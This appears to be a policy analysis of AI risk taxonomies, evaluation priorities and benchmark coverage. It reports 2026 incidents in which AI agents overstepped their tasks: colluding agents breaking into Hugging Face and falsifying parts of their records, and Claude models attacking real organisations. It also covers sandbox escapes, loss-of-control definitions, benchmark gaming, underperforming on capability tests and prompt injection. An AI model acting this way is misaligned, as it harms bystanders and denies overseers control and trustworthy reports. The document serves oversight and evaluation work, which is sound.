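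To use invented numbers, if the estimated chance of unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is 2%, and safeguards are expected to stop the resulting catastrophe 60% of the time, the remaining risk is at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If a shared error means that the true figures are 10% and 40%, the upper limit is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, more than seven times as high, though each claim in the argument might still look reasonable on its own.

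The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This review may catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that, with future systems, evidence may become suspect when AI models do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

### Why the lists converge

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The five organisations in the table read each other's documents, hired from the same small field and consulted many of the same experts. Their agreement on biological weapons and hacking is therefore weaker evidence that these are the right things to test than it would be if they had chosen them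 independently.

Several better arguments support the short list. An epidemic or a long power cut can't be undone, so a developer has to find out before release whether a model could help cause one. The tests are slow and expensive, and some need people with security clearances, who mostly work for governments rather than companies. When everyone tests the same few capabilities, results are easier to compare and laboratories can use each other's methods. For many of the remaining harms, someone else is already responsible. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool can break discrimination law whether or not anyone tested the model for bias, and the employer knows which jobs and applicants are involved.

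A short list of thresholds also keeps each one meaningful. If a framework had fourteen and a new model crossed six, managers would soon treat a crossing as routine.

The argument against this focus is that it leaves the hospital or employer using a model to test for the other harms. The developer's framework doesn't require tests for them, the American centre concentrates on other risks, and the EU code leaves the decision largely to the company. The hospital or employer usually has no access to the training data, no test staff and no say in when the developer updates the model. NIST listed these harms because it already had evidence of them. Legal definitions add to the problem because a harm spread thinly over millions of people never counts as a single incident, however large the total.

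Coverage is uneven even within the short list. The EU code and both state laws include radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. This may be partly because the materials for a nuclear weapon are so hard to obtain that a model's advice adds little. A company could publish this reasoning about bottlenecks.

Much of the dispute is over whether people would notice the other harms in time to correct them, which varies by harm. Users report abusive images quickly, and a developer can tighten its filters within days. A hospital that audits its records will find invented details, though perhaps only after a patient has had the wrong treatment. Homogenization is harder to notice, because if hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same model and it turns down the same people every time, each employer sees only its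 own rejections. Only the developer could look for this pattern before release, but none of the three frameworks includes a test for it.

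## Harms and capabilities that the categories miss

Homogenization is at least on NIST's list, so an employer or a regulator can ask a developer about it. A list helps less with problems its writers did not foresee. They may have left out the harm, so nobody looks for ways a model could cause it. They may have included the harm but left out the capability that leads to it, so evaluators test other capabilities. Or they may have included both but connected them wrongly, for example by assuming that only criminals would use a certain capability. A wrong connection is the hardest to notice, because evaluators can truthfully report that they tested for both the capability and the harm.

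By the end of 2026 there was a real case of each.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

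The attack began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible, because the benchmark's designers had unknowingly included some flaws that nobody could exploit. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

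METR's account is the best available, but its figures are approximate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that OpenAI's agents had falsified.

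Both NIST documents include the skill the agents used, AI 600-1 under information security and AI 800-1 in its appendix on cyber misuse. OpenAI was testing that skill when the break-in happened. The assumptions about who would use it and when were wrong.

A developer who follows AI 800-1 writes a threat profile that begins with an actor who might misuse the model. The Hugging Face incident had no such actor, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The draft also times its safeguards around release, with mitigation before it and monitoring for misuse after it. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The runs also included other models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI was the user in every case.

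AI 800-1 does have one security objective that applies before release, which is to protect the model from theft by outsiders. OpenAI instead needed to stop the agents from getting out.

Marginal risk is also a poor guide here, because it covers only what a model adds for attackers. Suppose a company finds that its new model adds little for criminals because a rival already sells an equally good one. That finding may be correct, but it doesn't measure the danger to bystanders during testing. Without the test, these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, so all of the harm was additional.

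A category for loss of control would not have been enough to prevent this. The EU code already had one, and OpenAI's framework covered part of the subject. Either document might lead a company to test whether a model can escape its overseers, but these agents escaped during a test of something else.

### When the test itself is the danger

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own, involving Claude Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by a Claude model.

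| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 21 July 2026 | 30 July and September 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack | One at a time, in seven runs | Agents in a small number of runs |
| Internet access | Withheld, but the agents obtained it | Open by mistake, although the prompts denied it | Given on purpose |

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A few agents used that access against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure what they could do.

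These were sensible choices for finding out what a criminal could do with the model, and they fit NIST's advice on elicitation. But the more closely a test copies an attacker's situation, the more harm the model can do if it goes beyond its task. A test plan therefore needs its own assessment of who could be harmed, including people not involved in the test.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. Some of these controls may make the tests less realistic, so evaluators may have to accept a less certain estimate of what an attacker could do.

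The incidents also show that a list can include a fault that the tests based on it fail to find. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic identified two recurring faults in its models. These were recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, and the EU's list of propensities already included lawlessness and departing from human intent. But before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within its boundaries.

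Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to know what the lower figure means for real use. In a related simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

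These cases are also hard to classify by cause. The MIT database classifies risks partly by whether the outcome was expected, which here depends on what the model took to be true. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said that this claim was too strong to base only on what the models had written. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An evaluator who had classified all the July cases as accidents would have had to reconsider in September.

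### Loss of control falls between two documents

Executive Order 14110 named evasion of human control as a dangerous capability, but neither of the NIST documents that followed has a category for the resulting harm, loss of control. AI 600-1 kept its scope manageable by leaving out risks that NIST considered speculative and hard to evaluate, and AI 800-1 did so by covering only misuse by people.

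In September 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, commented on the first draft of AI 800-1. MIRI (2024) accepted that the draft covered only misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. MIRI also warned that misuse can make these other risks worse. For example, a gang might run a powerful agent without containment, and the agent might attack targets the gang never chose.

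MIRI objected that the draft relied too heavily on tests. It argued that capability measurements were so uncertain that they might not be a useful basis for decisions, and that evaluations could create a false sense of security. It recommended that developers commit firmly to halting development, as well as limiting deployment, if a model crosses certain capability thresholds. A commitment to halt development would have mattered in July 2026, because a rule about deployment has no effect on a prototype that a company never intends to deploy.

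After the break-ins, loss of control was no longer speculative by NIST's own standard. In October 2026, three US agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) It defines an "SI control incident" as an event that meets three conditions:

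1. One or more AI agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't need an outside victim. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. These definitions fill much of the gap between the two older documents because they require neither a malicious person nor a released model.

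The October definition is also broader than the wording of the 2023 order, because it applies whether or not deception is involved. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, which fits the order's phrase about evading control through deception. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, so the four Claude incidents would arguably not fit the order's wording.

The word "implicit" matters for the Anthropic cases because the prompts stated that the models had no internet access but did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore broke no explicit rule about its target. Most people would say that an exercise against a fictional company implicitly rules out attacking a real one, but evaluators could disagree in a closer case. The agencies tell developers to state the boundaries of each task clearly, which would leave fewer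 such cases.

The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target rather than the source. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making payments without permission or moving machinery in ways its operator had forbidden. A developer that monitors only for intrusions could miss such incidents.

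The definition helps an organisation recognise and report an incident, but it is not a test of a model. Most of the testing the agencies recommend is of the containment. They advise developers to have both people and AI systems try to defeat it before relying on it. The agencies have not settled how to score an incident's severity, so for now each organisation has to decide what counts as "significant".

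### An unlisted skill in codebreaking

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. It has no entry of its own among the nine dangerous capabilities of 2023, the EU's fourteen capabilities or NIST's twelve risks. It could fit under hacking or information security, which all three lists include. But hacking tests usually involve finding and exploiting faults in software, and software without such faults can still rely on a weak cipher.

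On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

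The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of an attack, so reducing a key from 128 bits of strength to 64 cuts the steps an attacker needs from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind several new standards. One described a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. The other three papers supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, initially found that the attack does not break the current US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident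 in its standards.

Neither result caused any harm, because no one was using HAWK yet and the lattice attack would need a quantum computer. The people who found these weaknesses were looking for them and published what they found, but a government that found a similar attack might keep it secret and read other countries' messages for years.

Existing tests would have given little warning. Capture-the-flag collections include cryptography puzzles, but these generally contain a planted mistake with a known solution. The mathematics benchmarks the US government's AI centre used in May were nearly saturated, so they could not identify which model was capable of new research. An evaluator could test for cryptanalysis by asking a model to attack old schemes that experts have since broken, but would have to make sure that the published attacks were not in the model's training data.

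There is a good case for listing cryptanalysis separately, because it calls for a different response from other hacking skills. A company can often fix a software flaw with an update, but replacing a cryptographic standard can take many years because it requires agreement on a new standard and changes to a huge number of products. The replacement also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded.

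List writers can look for missing capabilities by starting from the assumptions behind a society's defences, rather than by adding an entry for every branch of mathematics, which could make the list useless. Banks, for example, assume that criminals cannot guess passwords quickly, that staff can recognise a customer's voice, and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A model that undermines any of these assumptions could cause harm, so each one suggests a capability to test. List writers using this method would have found cryptanalysis without having to predict that models would soon be good at it.

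### Harms that appear only with many agents

Most evaluations test one model at a time, so they could not have shown the cooperation that the July break-in depended on. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that risked their own scores and shared the results.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attack needs three pieces of information, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding each one. A single agent finds all three with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only about 0.6%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group gets any one piece is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the chance that it gets all three is about 79%. The skill of each agent is the same throughout. (The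 calculation assumes that the agents' results are independent, and real copies of one model would probably get stuck in the same places.)

Reading individual transcripts may not reveal the cooperation either. If OpenAI had launched exactly 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would have been 3.5% of them, and a reviewer who read 20 random transcripts would have had about a 49% chance of seeing no attacker. Even a participant's transcript might show only a small technical job that another agent had requested. METR estimated that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

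The EU's lists include collusion and interaction with other AI systems. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. To test for collusion, evaluators would have to run many agents together and vary their number, tasks and means of communication. This takes far more resources than testing one agent, and success in small groups may not predict what a thousand agents would do.

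### Slow effects across society

Some harms are too small to measure in any one person. Suppose a chatbot's answers cause a net one in every thousand users to switch from one election candidate to the other. With 40 million users, that is 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Researchers would need to compare about 4 million users with 4 million non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift in an otherwise even race. No company could run such a trial before a release. It could only test for stronger persuasion in a smaller group, and even a weak effect there could be enough to decide a close election.

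Other harms develop because people change their habits. Junior doctors who always let a model summarise patients' records may become worse at noticing its mistakes, so more mistakes could reach patients even if the model makes fewer. Only a study that follows the doctors for years could show this.

A list can include these harms, as the MIT database does with its domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm, but developers cannot determine by testing a model before release whether they will occur. Election researchers, hospitals and statistical agencies are better placed to look for them after release, if developers give them data on how people use the models. NIST could make its list more useful by marking which risks developers can test for before release and which someone else has to monitor. Otherwise, a company may treat a quick test for political bias as a measure of its chatbot's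 effect on an election.

### How quickly the lists change

An incomplete list can be revised, and NIST said in 2024 that later versions of AI 600-1 could add speculative risks. It would be unfair to blame the agency for missing an event that few people expected, and a list of every imaginable danger would not help anyone choose tests. But the possibility of revision excuses gaps only if the revisions come soon enough, which readers can check from the dates.

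| Event | Time until the October 2026 key practices |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 names evasion of human control (October 2023) | Three years |
| MIRI looks forward to guidance on accidents and misalignment (September 2024) | Just over two years |
| A Claude model breaks into outside systems, though nobody notices (January 2026) | Nine months |
| AISI releases a test of whether agents can escape their sandboxes (March 2026) | Seven months |
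| OpenAI discloses its break-in (21 July 2026) | About three months |

Three months is fast for guidance that three government agencies had to agree on, but they responded much more slowly to warnings than to the event. AISI had a benchmark for sandbox escapes four months before OpenAI's agents escaped, so at least one government body considered the risk real enough to test. NIST was also considering unintended actions before July. It held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May but did not publish the report until 2 November, almost six months later.

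Three months is also long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after the break-in but before the key practices. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So a model more prone to one of the behaviours in question was already on the market when the agencies defined the problem.

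The older documents change even more slowly. NIST published its draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework nearly four years after version 1.0. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk were designed for narrow systems, before frontier models existed. The key practices are also a separate document and do not amend AI 600-1 or AI 800-1, so a company that uses only those two to plan its tests will still find no category for loss of control.

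NIST seems to handle its taxonomy of attacks better. It labels the November draft a 2026 edition, which suggests it plans to issue more, and the draft's new index of attacks on agents lets readers refer to specific entries. Regular editions would suit lists of capabilities too, especially if each edition listed what had changed and why.

Britain's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An assessment just before release comes too late for these. AISI wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements.

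Other proposals would also move checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces, but much of the risk depends on what happens inside the company. GovAI wants these evaluators to examine how the company monitors and restricts its own agents, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. That is about how long the agencies took to respond to the break-ins, but the reports would not depend on an incident happening first.

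A committee of British MPs doubts that voluntary measures are enough. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including weak controls on training and on internal use before release, and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

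Reporting also matters for the lists, because their writers cannot respond to events they have not heard of. Even a company that wants to disclose its incidents may not find them all. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, which it found only in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

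## Deciding what to test with limited resources

Evaluators with three weeks for testing need a way to choose where to start, because even a complete and current list of categories does not rank its entries. The public comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, from 2024, include arguments for starting with the most severe harms, for starting with harms that are already happening, and for spreading tests over as many categories as possible.

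### Three rules for choosing

The best case for severity came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons. It argued that nobody can test a model for every possible biological accident or crime, so developers should spend their limited capacity on pandemic risks first. It wanted standard tests for two kinds of model:

- models that make it much faster or easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories
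- models that substantially help someone create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological constructs, that could start a pandemic.

The center's reason was that once such an outbreak begins, there may be little chance of stopping it from spreading worldwide. It also thought a narrow target would produce better tests. The question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague, because two evaluators could test for it in quite different ways.

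The center's other three requests were about scope. It asked NIST to state that the guidance covers large biological models, to add advice for them, and either to cover accidental misuse or to say that the guidance doesn't cover it and write a separate document. Its main example of a biological model was ESM3, which was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins and has 98 billion parameters in its largest version. A team that thinks only of chatbots could follow the severity rule and never test such a model.

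The case for testing for harms that are already happening can draw on evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, jointly objected that the draft left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argued that these harms are probably at least as common as other kinds of misuse, and that leaving them out suggests to developers that they matter less. They also cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online show intimate images of people who did not consent, and noted that such images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people.

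CDT and Data & Society asked NIST to include these harms, not to put them first. But their evidence supports testing first for harms that are already common. For these harms, evaluators can talk to victims, study past cases and check whether a test predicts what happens to people. They can't check a test of pandemic risk that way. However, a rule that puts common harms first always reacts late. Before July 2026, it would have given no priority to the chance that agents might break out of a test and attack another company.

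The two groups also wanted developers to consult social scientists and affected communities, warn customers how easily safeguards can fail, and explain how they weigh risks against benefits. CDT (2025) was more accepting of the second draft. It agreed that one document cannot cover every risk, but said that omitting a risk should not deter developers from working on it.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) makes the clearest argument for breadth. EPIC, a privacy group, wanted developers to manage misuse together with the older risks of AI, because one kind of weakness can lead to another. For example, someone who deliberately introduces a bias into a model used in financial services could destabilise a market, so testing for bias can also test security. Attackers can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data,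 so poor privacy gives them information to steal. EPIC asked NIST to cover bias in the guidance, address privacy under all seven objectives, and explain the trade-offs of open models and privacy-protecting techniques.

If risks are connected in this way, evaluators should run at least a few tests in every category, but this does not mean that every category deserves equal time.

In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the Center for Data Innovation (part of the think tank ITIF), Omaar (2024) instead asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to add a way of reporting incidents after release. Developers could then test for predictable risks before release and watch for the others afterwards. Omaar also asked for separate advice for open and closed models and, almost two years before the break-in at Hugging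 Face, for attention to systems of many agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next.

Any of these rules can give top priority to a test that nobody knows how to run. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information companies, raised this problem. It wanted NIST to acknowledge the limits of measurement and to label a practice "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking.

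### What a test is worth

A rough calculation can combine severity with likelihood:

value of a test = harm × chance that the model has the capability × chance that the test detects it

A test is valuable only if its result would change a decision. All the numbers in the example below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Test A: help with a pandemic virus | Test B: voice cloning for fraud |
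|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that the model has the capability | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that the test detects it | 80% | 80% |
| Value | 16 | 12 |
| Value if the company will apply the safeguards against A anyway | 0 | 12 |

Test A comes first if the company would add safeguards only after a bad result. If the company has already decided to apply its strictest biological safeguards whatever the test shows, test A is worth nothing, even though a pandemic would be just as bad, and the team should run test B. If there is only a 50% chance that the company would apply the safeguards anyway, A is worth 8 and B still comes first.

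However, "whatever the test shows" has to be literally true. If a reassuring result would let the company relax safeguards that block vaccine researchers, test A could still change a decision. The formula omits this benefit because it counts only the harm a test helps prevent.

The formula is also a reason to test more categories. Once the team has run test A, a second test for the same capability helps only if it detects the capability when test A misses it. If the second test also has an 80% detection rate, and the two tests miss the capability independently, it is worth 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2. Test B is worth almost four times as much, so the team should run it next, even though its category is less dangerous.

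The time or money a test takes can also reverse the order. If test A is worth 16 and takes two weeks, and test B is worth 12 and takes one, A is worth 8 per week and B is worth 12. Few costs are published, but they differ enough to affect the choice. METR estimates that one laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, almost five times as much as the leading virology question set.

Evaluations differ even more in how long they take. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the software tools that an agent is using. An evaluation takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox (an isolated computer environment). About 31% of the failures ToolEmu reports are false alarms, so a team could use it for screening and repeat only the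 reported failures in a sandbox. For example, screening 32 scenarios would take 8 hours and checking six reported failures another 48, compared with 256 hours to run all 32 in the sandbox. The team would still miss any failure that did not occur with the imitated tools.

The least reliable input is usually the chance that the model has the capability. If experts' estimates for test A range from 0.2% to 10%, the test's value ranges from 1.6 to 80. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation can't decide between tests of similar value, but it makes people state their guesses so that others can dispute them.

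For common harms, developers can measure some of the inputs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how often people make them. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests in the paper's data, and sexual content 5.93%. By the formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 conversations and a request for sexual content about once in 110. (The paper's table gives a much lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) These rates measure exposure rather than harm, and one dangerous answer to a suicidal user could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories written for adults.

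The value formula leaves out three benefits of testing. One is that the results help evaluators assess later models. If they skip test A for three releases because the safeguards are already in place, they will have no earlier scores to compare with the fourth model's, and so no record of how fast the capability was growing.

Another is public trust. Parents may want evidence that a company tested its chatbot for sexual content involving children, even if the company is sure the chatbot would pass. The third is deterrence. If a government might test any category, developers have a reason to take care in all of them, including those it rarely checks. An agency that wants this effect should choose a few of its tests at random, though the formula would never lead it to do so.

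### What the benchmarks cover

In practice, evaluators often test what is easy to measure. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's code of practice. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, then chose five benchmarks that these companies used and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

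Experts labelled each question in a sample of 597 with the EU categories it tested. The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The table shows some of the results, averaged across the six benchmarks so that the largest benchmark does not dominate. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can count under several categories.

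| EU category | Questions | Average share of relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Handling several media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
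| CBRN weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Working autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The figure for hallucination is too high. Most of the questions behind it come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that makes up 59% of the whole set. Prandi and colleagues counted these questions as tests of hallucination because a model that gets a fact wrong has said something false. But a model that picks the wrong answer in a multiple-choice exam may not know the right one. The figure for handling several media has a similar flaw, since many of the questions counted there only describe a picture in words.

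The low figures are also flawed, because the researchers left out specialist tests of dangerous capabilities, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biology tests from SecureBio. The agreement scores are little help for rare categories. Only 17 of the 194,955 questions were about weapons, so a roughly proportional sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the experts could hardly check whether Gemini recognised such questions.

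Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four mandatory risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN weapons, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, test manipulation directly.

Even so, a company could not use these six benchmarks as serious evidence about any of the four risks. This finding applies only to the six benchmarks; developers and governments run separate tests for weapons and hacking.

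Later studies found more variety. Li and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and found six that mainly test autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026. They warn that such counts overstate how thorough the testing is. All six put agents in sandboxes, and only three directly measure what a model is inclined to do. None of the 40 focuses on whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords its task. One researcher made the initial classifications and language models then looked for mistakes, but no second person checked them independently.

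The existing tests for a category may not be good ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss of control as only "weakly plausible" on the experimental evidence because the experiments are often too artificial to support a firmer conclusion, not because models did well in them.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks with prepared questions, while just two look for unforeseen problems. Most (79%) rely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, so the rest would give little help to a team that wanted to apply the severity rule.

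*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each one on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison puts developers at a disadvantage, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, but scored developers' reports even when they contained none.

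The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that companies pay more attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech, partly because they know better how to measure it. Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Ease of measurement cannot fully explain what developers report. They reported environmental impacts fairly often until the third quarter of 2023 and much less afterward, even though they could still measure their electricity use. One interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies did not want to look bad.

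### When the list becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If a regulator publishes a fixed list of tests, developers can train their models to pass them without making the models much safer. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks when it trained GPT-4. Similarly, a developer might train a model to refuse 500 published requests for help with fraud, but the model might still comply with reworded requests.

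Training on a listed problem can be legitimate, because a regulator wants developers to fix the problems on its list. But the improvement should extend beyond the test. If a model refuses 95% of the published requests but only 70% of new ones of the same kind, much of its score comes from having learned the test. An evaluator can check for this by keeping some requests secret.

A developer can also pass safety tests by making the model less useful. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task could get an excellent score on many of them. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to stay below a threshold benefits when its model does badly, so it has a reason to put little effort into elicitation.

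Fixed lists can also encourage superficial compliance. A company that has to report something under "manipulation" may pick the cheapest test with that word in its title. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that drawing attention to gaps in reporting could have this effect.

Without a shared list, however, each developer can test only the subjects on which its model does well, and readers may not notice the gaps. A shared list makes them visible and lets a regulator ask why one company tested for manipulation and another did not. The interviews also suggest that some tests will not happen unless somebody requires them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents evidence under a shared list, the EU code's risks, and shows where data are missing, partly because people tend to read too much into a combined score.

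Companies that share a list of categories can still produce results that aren't comparable if each chooses its own tests within a category. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is expected, because the benchmarks cover three different risks. But two of them cover the same risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on one of these two benchmarks, and none succeeded on the other.

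Li and colleagues see the bad result as a real weakness in the models. The attacks may differ that much, but an error in one of the set-ups could also explain such an extreme contrast, so somebody should repeat the test. The low agreement across all four benchmarks is also less striking than it looks, because ten of the twelve models tied at zero on one of them, so that benchmark hardly ranks the models. Still, a company that had to report one result for prompt injection could choose either benchmark, and its readers would reach opposite conclusions depending on the choice.

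The best compromise is probably to fix the categories and a small set of common tests, keep some of the questions secret, and require developers to look for further risks themselves. The EU code already requires developers to look for risks beyond the four that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a mandatory minimum, but it does not fix the tests.

### Looking beyond the list

In open-ended probing, often called red teaming, evaluators give people a model and a goal and let them decide how to pursue it. A good team may find a problem that nobody had listed. CDT and Data & Society recommended including experts in the harm concerned, teaching the team known ways around safeguards, and letting it test with the same tools and filters that the released product will have. They warned against choosing experts too narrowly, since specialists in complex cyberattacks may overlook a simple phishing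 email. They also warned that badly run red teaming can become "security theater", which reassures people without finding much.

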